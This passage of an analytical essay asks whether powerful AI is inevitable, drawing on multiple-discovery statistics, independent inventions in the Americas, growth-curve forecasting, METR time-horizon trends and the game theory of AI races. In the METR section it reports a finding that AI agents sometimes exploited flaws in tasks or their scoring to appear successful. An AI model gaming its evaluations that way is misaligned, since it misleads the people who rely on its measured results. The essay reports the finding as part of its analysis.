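In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand ripe apples. Two or three people will reach for some of the apples, and nobody will reach for others. When many people each have a small chance of hitting any given target, the number who hit it follows a Poisson distribution. If ripe inventions average *m* independent makers over some period, the share with exactly *k* makers is *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ/*k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (or 1 when *k* is zero).

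If ripe inventions average one maker each, about 37 percent of them (1/*e*) have no maker, another 37 percent have one, and 26 percent have more than one. The table compares this with a world where the average is still one, but half the inventions average two makers and the other half have none, perhaps because nobody thinks they are worth the trouble.

| Independent makers | Every invention averages one | Half average two, half have none |
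| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.8% | 56.8% |
| One | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Two or more | 26.4% | 29.7% |

In the uneven world, half the inventions never appear, and chance leaves a few more unmade. But a historian there would see more evidence for inevitability, because she could study only inventions that somebody had made. About 69 percent of those would be multiples, compared with 42 percent in the even world. So a high proportion of multiples in the record doesn't show that people rarely miss an invention.

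Price found that his model fitted Merton's cases fairly well. For a thousand apples, it predicts 184 with two hands and 61 with three, close to Merton's 179 pairs and 51 triples. In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on 579 multiples and got a good fit with an average of about 0.8 makers per possible discovery, which implies that nearly 45 percent would go unmade. Price and Simonton could only infer these unmade discoveries, which nobody observed, from the relative numbers of pairs, triples and larger groups.

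An invention missed in one period may still be made later. If an invention averages one maker per decade and people keep trying, it averages five over fifty years, and the chance that nobody makes it falls below 1 percent. This supports "inevitable" in the sense of "sooner or later", as long as the conditions last. The argument doesn't apply to inventions that nobody is trying to make.

There is some evidence that discoverers are spread unevenly across discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that later authors cited in place of an older one. When several papers displaced the same older paper, they counted them as one multiple discovery. Discoveries with a great many discoverers were much more common than the Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues take this as support for Merton's view that discoveries arise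 from their historical context. But we can't tell from this result how many other discoveries people missed. Their test for whether papers made the same discovery is also loose, since two papers can supersede a third for different reasons. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identifies two technical problems with the citation index they used. A single missing citation can move a paper from one end of the index's scale to the other, and the index can miss a simultaneous discovery if one discoverer cites the other.

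Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about inevitability than some people who quote him. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which researchers had barely identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed. He warned funding agencies against cutting what they saw as wasteful duplication, because with fewer people working on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

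### Shared assumptions and loose descriptions

The Poisson model treats inventors as independent, but most belong to the same scientific world. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, explains that the concept of multiple discovery places scientists in a community whose continuing exchange of ideas fosters their discoveries. Merton similarly argued that scientists who are far apart still respond to much the same social and intellectual forces.

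Two people can even arrive at the same wrong theory. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes the theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, which Goethe and the naturalist Lorenz Oken both proposed. Because the theory is wrong, the anatomy of the skull can't explain why they agreed. More likely they shared assumptions common among German naturalists of their time. Shared assumptions matter less for machines, because they can't make a faulty telephone work, but they do affect which machines people try to build.

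The number of multiples also depends on how loosely someone describes an invention. Ogburn and Thomas listed the Cowles process for aluminium beside those of Hall and Héroult, but the Cowles brothers made alloys in an electric furnace and did not use cryolite. All three processes fit the description "an electrical way to get aluminium out of its ore", but only Hall's and Héroult's fit "electrolysis in molten cryolite". Similarly, Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine two years before Charles Parsons did, but it was of a different type. Counts based on loose descriptions support only a loose reading of the word "roughly" in the Mechanize essay.

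### Societies that developed apart

Wars offer a partial test of how much shared journals and teachers matter, because they cut some inventors off from others. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85 percent. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. However, Clancy notes that the number of American mathematics papers hardly changed after the two communities reconnected, so either the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain or both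 sides had found them.

The Americas were isolated for far longer. People arrived from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and the sea later covered the land between Siberia and Alaska. Norse sailors briefly settled in Newfoundland around the year 1000, and Polynesians probably reached South America, but archaeologists have no good evidence that either group brought farming, writing or cities.

Farming is the strongest case of convergence. People in the Middle East were growing wheat and barley by about 10,500 years ago. People in Mexico had domesticated squash by about 10,000 years ago and were growing maize by about 9,000 years ago. Farming also began independently in China, the Andes and New Guinea. Human beings had existed for at least 200,000 years without farming, so these starts are unlikely to have clustered by coincidence. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001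 that farming was impossible in the unstable climate of the last Ice Age but compulsory in the long run afterwards, because farming peoples outgrew their neighbors. Most Aboriginal Australians did not become crop farmers before Europeans arrived, although they managed the land with fire and some built elaborate traps for eels. A defender of the argument has to treat Australia as either a late case or an exception.

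Cities and states also appeared on both sides of the ocean. Uruk, in Mesopotamia, was a large city before 3000 BCE. People at Caral in Peru were building pyramids by about 2600 BCE, and Teotihuacan in Mexico had perhaps 100,000 people at its height around 400 CE. Scribes in Mesopotamia were writing before 3000 BCE, and people in southern Mexico developed writing independently some 2,500 years later. But not every large state needed writing. The Incas governed about ten million people without writing as scholars usually define it, and kept accounts on knotted cords.

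The order of inventions varied too. Farmers in the Middle East grew crops for about two thousand years before they made much pottery, while people in Japan made pots thousands of years before they farmed. The people of Caral irrigated cotton and built pyramids but had no pottery. Andean smiths became highly skilled with gold and copper, and metalworking seems to have reached Mexico from the south by sea. But nobody in the Americas learned to smelt iron, and when the Spanish arrived with steel swords in 1519, Aztec warriors were using blades of volcanic glass.

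Barnett and colleagues leave out most of these differences when they compare the Spanish with the Aztecs. They list similarities, some of them striking: irrigation, street grids around central plazas, dyed cotton, money, the concept of zero, monarchs, nobles and tax officials. But the Spanish got zero from India through the Arab world, and much else from other parts of the Old World. The comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, which makes it a sample of two, or perhaps three if one counts Mexico and the Andes separately. Drago adds that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states of their own, because they lacked the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere.

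Archaeological evidence supports a limited claim of convergence: people with a stable climate and suitable plants tend to take up farming, and dense farming populations tend to build cities. The timing is much less regular. Mesopotamia had cities about three thousand years before Mexico did.

### Wheels without carts

Barnett and his co-founders include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Archaeologists in Mexico have dug up small clay animals with axles and wheels, most made centuries before the Aztec empire. They have not found a cart, a barrow or a potter's wheel from before the Spanish conquest. In 1922 Ogburn thought people had probably invented the wheel only once, and he asked why. Further finds in the 1940s convinced archaeologists that the Mexican wheels were genuine. So people very probably invented the wheel at least twice, but in Mexico they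 did not use it for transport.

The usual explanation is that Mexico had no animals to pull a cart. Horses had died out in the Americas about ten thousand years earlier, and the Aztecs' main domestic animals were dogs and turkeys. Much of the country is steep, and the Aztec capital stood in a lake, where one canoe could carry as much as dozens of porters.

Drago rejects this explanation. He points out that people can push barrows and handcarts themselves, and that the Aztecs already used slaves to move goods. The Maya built raised roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. The Incas had llamas, which can pull carts, but put the cargo on the animals' backs. He concludes that civilisations either have some choice about which technologies to pursue or don't always invent the best one.

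His second possibility fits the wheelbarrow better than the first. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there, around the thirteenth century, so the Aztecs may not have thought of one. The absence of the potter's wheel is stronger evidence against the draught-animal explanation, since a potter's wheel needs neither an animal nor a road. The llamas are weaker evidence, because Inca roads had long flights of steps, where a cart would have been useless even if a llama could pull it.

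A society without carts wasn't necessarily backward, either. From late antiquity, traders across much of the Middle East gave up carts for camels, which carried goods more cheaply and didn't need roads. This supports the idea that people tend to adopt whatever works best where they live, but it counts against the Mechanize essay's stronger claim that "certain technological and social structures must emerge at given developmental stages". The people of Mexico might eventually have built carts, but we can't know because the Spanish brought their own.

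### How soon inventions follow their prerequisites

Testing the claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible requires evidence about how long they were delayed. One source is the historical tech tree, an interactive timeline that Étienne Fortier-Dubois created and described in the magazine Asterisk. It runs from stone tools to robotaxis, with more than 1,550 entries and over 1,700 links showing how one led to another. He compiled it mainly from Wikipedia, generally including an invention if it had its own page and gave people a new capability. He usually dates each one to its first practical version.

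Some delays in the tree are short. British and American engineers were experimenting with unmanned aircraft during the First World War, little more than a decade after the Wright brothers first flew. Others are very long. An hourglass needs blown glass, which people in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of one is in an Italian painting from 1338, when Europeans already had mechanical clocks. Drago also cites a geared device that the ancient Greeks built to track the heavens in the second century BCE. Nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century.

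A link in the tree often shows that one invention influenced another without being necessary to it. The astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the rotating mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera that photographed Venus crossing the sun in 1874, and his camera led indirectly to the movie camera. Another mechanism might have worked as well. The tree's overall shape is also weak evidence for a fixed order. Fortier-Dubois describes it as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its arrows never lead back to where they started. Any history in which inventions are influenced only by earlier ones would have this shape, even if people had invented completely different things.

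The tree can't show how often technologies were invented more than once, because it usually includes only the first of several independent versions. It also leaves out things that people could have made but never did. Fortier-Dubois writes that nobody can extrapolate from it to the next big technology.

### One research community for AI

Barnett and colleagues estimate one such delay for AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This two-year delay is much shorter than the hourglass's. But the computing power existed partly because companies were already buying chips to train neural networks, so the same investment helped produce both the prerequisite and the invention.

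Drago thinks that a few unusual decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. Google published the transformer design when secrecy would have been more profitable. Wealthy donors backed OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. If he is right, people greatly influenced the timing, and the founders of Mechanize can accept that.

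Several companies have built similar language models within a few years of one another, which is good evidence that AI doesn't depend on any one of them. The similarity is much weaker evidence that researchers who had never heard of the transformer would have built the same kind of model, because these companies' researchers read the same papers, move from one company to another and use chips from the same few suppliers.

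Soviet computing might have provided an independent comparison. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working electronic computer by 1950, built with little help from abroad, and engineers in Moscow later built one that used base three instead of base two. But in the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's machines. No separate research community has developed AI since then, so nobody can check whether one would have developed it the same way.

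The evidence is better on whether somebody in the existing community will succeed. Many people can see in advance that powerful AI would be important, which puts it among the inventions least likely to depend on a single maker. Suppose it is within reach and, on average, five makers would build it independently over some period. The chance that nobody would build it in that time is less than 1 percent. If governments or investors reduced the average to half a maker, the chance would rise to about 61 percent. Studies of past inventions can't establish the average for AI or show that powerful AI is within reach.

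## Growth curves and what they allow us to predict

Forecasters usually judge how close powerful AI is by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. How far they can trust the extension depends on the kind of growth, which is often impossible to identify from the early measurements.

### Why early growth looks alike

Something that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period. Growth along an S-curve starts out in almost the same way but slows as it nears a limit. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

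X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. The growth rate depends on how much growth has already happened and how much remains. A few rabbits in a fenced field, for example, have few young. A larger population has many more, but its growth slows as it nears the number of rabbits the grass can feed. Long before the midpoint, the formula gives almost exactly the same values as an exponential.

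The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

In year five the two S-curves differ by only about 3 percent, although one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other's. A forecaster whose measurements were off by 5 percent could not distinguish the curves from each other or from an exponential.

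Modis, the physicist who reads Kurzweil's data as the middle of an S-curve, estimates in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that most people would notice the difference between an exponential and an S-curve once the exponential is 15 percent higher. By then the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is a little over seven times the current level. Someone with good data and no sign of a bend can therefore expect at least a sevenfold increase, provided that the growth is logistic. Growth can also stop abruptly, as it did with the speed of airliners.

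### Kurzweil against Modis

Modis believes that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this for individual technologies, but under his law of accelerating returns, new S-curves take over from old ones indefinitely. Modis replies that such a series is itself bounded by a larger S-curve. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and came in four waves that together form one S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answers that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

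The main question is therefore where the ceiling is, and Modis has a poor record of locating ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and concluded that it had already peaked in the United States, at 72 percent of the population. He repeated the figure in 2012. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92 percent and still rising, though they note that Modis had called his forecast notional. An S-curve was the right kind of curve, since internet use can't exceed 100 percent, but Modis put the ceiling at least twenty percentage points too low.

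Modis did worse with computer chips. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's newest large chip at the time had about 3 billion, which implies a limit of roughly 25 billion. Apple released a processor with 57 billion in 2021. Modis was counting Intel's chips, but the limit was supposed to come from the technology, which Apple's suppliers also used. His curve for American oil implied that annual production would keep declining. Fracking reversed the decline, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 record.

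Modis was aware of the uncertainty. When he fitted world population from 1900 to 2009, the curve levelled off below ten billion. When he used data going back to the time of Christ, it levelled off at 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. He gave the second ceiling a margin of error of up to 75 percent, but even the bottom of that range is more than forty times the first ceiling. He suggested that both curves could be right if new S-curves followed the present one. He also thought a new phase of internet growth might begin after a slow decade. But if a new S-curve can start whenever growth passes a predicted ceiling, almost no data could count against the method. Kurzweil's series of S-curves has the same problem unless he specifies when each replacement should arrive.

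Exponential forecasts have failed too. Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the data that Kurzweil had borrowed from him, a list of major milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. The exponential predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, and neither happened. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, written twenty years after his original study, Modis writes that an exponential would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he has seen none. Others might count the rise of deep learning as one. The failure is also stronger evidence against this particular fit than against Kurzweil, who put the singularity in 2045. The S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and Modis thinks it could be a cluster of achievements that includes AI.

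### Forecasts with error bands

A forecaster can avoid guessing a ceiling by asking how often trends like this one have continued. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the cost of technologies. They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. If a factory fire makes a product more expensive this year, the model predicts that the usual rate of decline will resume from the new, higher price, rather than that the price will return to its old trend line.

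To forecast a technology's cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past m years and assume it will continue. The expected squared error is then roughly proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term reflects shocks that accumulate over time, and the second reflects the chance that the m-year average is wrong, an error that repeats in every future year. With five years of data, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large. They widened their error bands further because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next.

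They tested the method by taking each year in their records, hiding the later data and forecasting up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, neoprene and Japanese beer. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, although progress at the longest range tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

They then applied the method to solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10 percent a year since 1980. A panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and their estimates give a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030. They also found a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Even with that uncertainty, the forecast was useful to anyone planning a power station.

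Even these odds are probably too favorable for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and, reasonably, dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. The 13 included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. But a forecaster looking at a young technology doesn't know which group it will end up in. Solar cells and commercial nuclear power both came into use in the 1950s. The price of solar modules then fell by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose two- or threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of that cost were too low by roughly a factor of three.

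Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improved fastest did so least steadily from year to year. If this holds for AI, which has improved very quickly, forecasts of its progress need especially wide error ranges.

The method describes how costs have changed without explaining why. One explanation is Wright's law, under which cost falls as total production grows because manufacturers learn from making more. If that is the cause, people could stop the decline by making fewer panels, but this would make no difference if costs simply fall with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on total production with forecasts based on time, and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors go in the same direction and are about the same size. Production of most technologies grew fairly steadily during the periods studied,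 so total production and elapsed time increased together. The curves therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if people deliberately cut production, which is what the trajectory claim is about.

### The effort behind a steady trend

A steady trend may also depend on increasing effort to maintain it. The rate of progress is the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or how much progress each of them makes. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. In their 2020 paper on the decline in research productivity, Bloom and his co-authors estimated that each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

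If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a doubling that took chipmakers two years would have taken about 36 years with only their early-1970s research staff. The curve stayed smooth because a steep rise in hiring offset a steep fall in research productivity. Chipmakers kept hiring because better chips were profitable, so anyone who extended the curve was also predicting that chips would stay profitable enough to pay for a growing research staff.

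Spending on AI has grown much faster. Epoch AI, the nonprofit where the founders of Mechanize used to work, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its researchers also estimated that the cost of training them had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a training run costs $100 million and the cost keeps growing at that rate, a run ten years later will cost about $630 billion. Investors might pay that if they expected AI to earn more, but they would have to choose to, and they could change their minds. Cheaper chips and better methods could also keep AI improving for a while after spending levelled off.

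### How long a task AI can do

The trend most obviously relevant to powerful AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

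METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the best models' time horizons, depending on the year the trend starts. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 |
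| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | about 24 months | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 16 months | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 11 months | January 2027 |

The shorter periods reflect current conditions better but contain fewer models. A growth rate estimated from a short record is more likely to be wrong, which Farmer and Lafond's τ²/m term accounts for. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 and none for the trend since 2024.

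The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its previous set of tasks and 131 days with its new one. The new tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, which made the trend steeper. The results are least certain for long tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

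METR later corrected an error in its analysis, on 3 March 2026 according to the change log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The error was in regularization, a technique that keeps a statistical fit from taking extreme values. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page that tracks these figures, METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and its data file now gives about 12. The doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days, almost the same as before. At that rate, the lower starting point delays every predicted date by about five weeks, which matters much less than the choice of starting year.

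A harder problem is that the best models have outgrown METR's tasks. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If horizons had kept growing from 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 28 hours by early October at the slowest of the three rates and about 80 at the fastest. Both are above 16 hours, so the current tasks can't show which rate was right. Metavert also cites a finding that in at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the agent had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. Counting these as successes makes the horizon look longer than it is.

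Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. METR's trend also steepened around then. Since the index uses a much wider range of tests than METR does, the speed-up is unlikely to be due only to METR's choice of tasks. Neither organisation's data can show how long the faster progress will last.

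Informed people have disagreed about that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her forecasts for software engineering, she already thought them much too conservative, whereas most technology forecasters who miss their dates expect progress too soon. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, by contrast, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies have been spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. If a company raises the share of its computing budget that goes to this training from 1 percent to 50 percent, the training gets fifty times as much even if the total budget stays the same. After that, the share can only double, so further growth has to come mainly from a larger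 budget.

A slowdown could also go unnoticed for some time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. A 15 percent departure from the exponential, which Modis thought most people would notice, would be far too small to detect in data this uncertain. METR prefers to fit an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the early part of a logistic curve can produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

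### From a higher score to powerful AI

If the trend continues and an AI agent reaches a horizon of one working month, it would succeed about half the time on month-long tasks like METR's. Powerful AI has to match people at most intellectual work, which is a much broader requirement.

METR itself warns against treating the horizon as a measure of which jobs AI can do. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The people it hires to do the tasks start without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers rather than experienced staff. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

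Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's earlier task set. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate is about 50 percent, and an employer who needs all of those tasks done can't rely on it.

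Differences between fields might only delay powerful AI. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons were longer or shorter. Suppose the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the horizon in software and grows at the same rate. That field is 6.6 doublings behind software, or about a year and seven months at the fastest of METR's three rates and three and a half years at the slowest. If every important kind of intellectual work followed such a trend, the fields that lag would eventually reach the level software is at now. However, METR has measured only some kinds of work, and the kinds that are easiest to test may also be the ones AI learns most easily, since companies can train models on anything they can score automatically.

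Decades of technology data and several years of AI data support the forecast that scores will rise. The forecast that powerful AI will exist by a certain date is much less safe, because it also needs evidence that the scores reflect what people do at work and that no essential skill lags far behind.

### Three futures

Fisher and Severini describe three directions technology as a whole could take, depending on whether new bottlenecks outpace the innovations that overcome them. In stagnation, bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, so each advance takes more time and effort. In a steady state, the two grow at roughly the same rate. In a singularity, innovations grow faster, and each makes the next one easier. Fisher and Severini present these as ideal types and say history could alternate between them.

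METR's measure can illustrate how much the three futures differ. In this example, the horizon starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes 131 days. In stagnation, each later doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before; in the steady state, it takes the same time; and in the singularity, it takes 20 percent less time.

| Future | Time to a working month (167 hours) | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) |
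| --- | --- | --- |
| Stagnation | 22 months | 5.1 years |
| Steady state | 16 months | 2.6 years |
| Singularity | 12 months | 1.4 years |

The three dates for a working month fall within ten months of one another, so it would be hard to tell from the next two or three doublings which growth pattern progress was following, especially with error ranges as wide as METR's. The forecasts for a working year are almost four years apart. In the singularity case, the doubling times add up to no more than 655 days however many doublings there are, so the horizon would become infinite in less than two years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the pattern would have to break before then.

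A shorter doubling time alone doesn't show that a singularity has begun, because progress also speeds up when companies spend more, and spending can't accelerate forever. Continued acceleration with the same number of researchers and the same amount of computation would be better evidence, because the improvement would then have to come from the AI itself.

In this example, stagnation only delays a horizon of a working year, but an S-curve with a low enough ceiling would prevent it. If the ceiling were 100 hours, agents would never reach a horizon of a working month, yet a horizon of 12 hours would be only about 12 percent below the exponential, well within METR's margin of error. There is no particular reason to expect a ceiling at 100 hours.

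## Whether societies can decline a technology

Progress can also stop because people stop it. Those who expect any such attempt to fail usually reason from competition:

1. Powerful AI would give whoever has it a large advantage over everyone else.
2. Many governments and companies could build it.
3. None of them can trust all the others to abstain.
4. So at least one of them will build it.

Vinge makes a short version of this argument when he claims that competition would defeat any attempt to stop the research, and Dafoe's adaptationism extends it to centuries of rivalry. Even a government that would prefer a world without powerful AI may build it for fear that a rival will.

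### When racing pays

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who favor a race before arguing against it. Each of two countries can race or abstain, and the numbers show only the order of the outcomes from worst to best for each country.

| | B abstains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A abstains | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

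This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B abstains (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers overstate the benefits of racing. A country that rushes is more likely to lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Winning may also be worth less than it seems, because rivals could steal the finished model or attack the data centers. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those payoffs, racing is still better than abstaining if the rival races and no worse if the rival abstains, so a cautious government would probably keep racing.

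Suppose instead that racing alone is worth only 2, less than mutual restraint. Each country then does best by copying the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Inspections might be enough to prevent a race, because a government that was sure its rival was abstaining would want to abstain too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government with the same assurance would be tempted to race, so an agreement would also need penalties.

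Which game governments are playing depends largely on whether they expect to control the AI they build. Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that an AI likely to destroy its makers along with everyone else is worthless to them. There is no economic incentive to build such an AI, though people might build it by mistake. Governments might also disagree about the danger. If one puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent and its rival puts it at 1 percent, the first may be in a stag hunt while the second sees a race worth winning.

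The second premise, that many could build powerful AI, may also be overstated. Drago notes that very few researchers can advance the best models. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. For now, an agreement might need to bind only a few parties.

### One agreement instead of ten decisions

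Even an unreliable agreement can make a large difference. Suppose ten countries could build powerful AI, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none has built it after fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. Now suppose all ten sign an agreement not to build it, which has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, and somebody builds powerful AI as soon as it collapses. The chance that the agreement survives fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. This is much higher because the agreement replaces ten separate 2 percent annual risks with one.

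| Arrangement | Not built after 50 years | Not built after 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten separate countries, 2% a year each | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| One agreement, 2% a year | 36% | 2% |
| One agreement, 2% a year at first, halving every decade | 68% | 67% |
| One agreement, 2% a year at first, doubling every decade | 0.1% | 0% |

An agreement that could collapse in any year won't necessarily collapse eventually. If the yearly risk stays constant, collapse is bound to happen at some point. But if the risk halves every decade, the chance that the agreement never collapses is about 67 percent, because the yearly risks add up to only 0.4, however long the agreement lasts.

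The figures are invented, and the dispute is over whether the risk would rise or fall. It might fall as inspectors gained experience and people came to regard building powerful AI as unthinkable, or rise as chips became cheaper and methods more efficient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to rise when they discuss a proposal for countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage advanced AI projects. They think such threats could slow AI but not stop it permanently, because eventually nobody would need a big data center to go beyond today's best models.

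The 36 percent also depends on which countries join the agreement. If one equally capable country stays out, with its own 2 percent chance each year, the figure falls to about 13 percent.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively ceases. If he is right, no agreement to forgo one of these capabilities will last while research continues. He means research as a whole, so the conjecture implies that a ban on AI would eventually fail in a world that kept studying medicine and materials.

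But a permanent ban would be one of the exceptions he allows for, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that bans fail is already assuming that they do. He points out that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, which is a reason to expect the rising risk in the last row of the table. He also mentions a weaker version, in which people obtain most of the important capabilities, and under that version AI could be an exception.

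### Keeping machines and codes from other people

Past cases provide some evidence about how long refusals last and what makes them easier. Barnett and colleagues discuss most of the cases below, but not biological weapons.

| Technology | Who refused or restricted it | For how long | Substitutes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textile machinery | Britain banned exports | 1774 to 1843 | Hand spinning and weaving | Other countries got it after a delay |
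| Strong encryption | The United States limited exports | Until 2000 | Weaker encryption | A short delay abroad |
| Nuclear weapons | Most states that could build them | More than fifty years | Protection by an ally | Not prevented, but few states have them |
| Biological weapons | The United States, then most states by treaty | Since 1969 and 1975 | Nuclear and conventional weapons | The Soviet Union cheated |
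| Nuclear power | Italy and Germany; few new American plants | Decades | Coal, gas, water, and later wind and sun | Declined in some countries only |
| Human cloning | Dozens of countries by law, and most scientists | About thirty years | Fertility treatment | No confirmed birth so far |

Parliament banned the export of textile machinery to keep it from foreigners, but it wanted British mills to use the machines, so Britain was not declining the technology. For the ban to work, customs officers had to stop every smuggler and every emigrant who remembered how the machines were built. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769. Samuel Slater, who had trained under one of Arkwright's partners, sailed to America in 1789 and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Barnett and colleagues are right that the ban failed, although they date it to the early nineteenth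 century, when it was already decades old.

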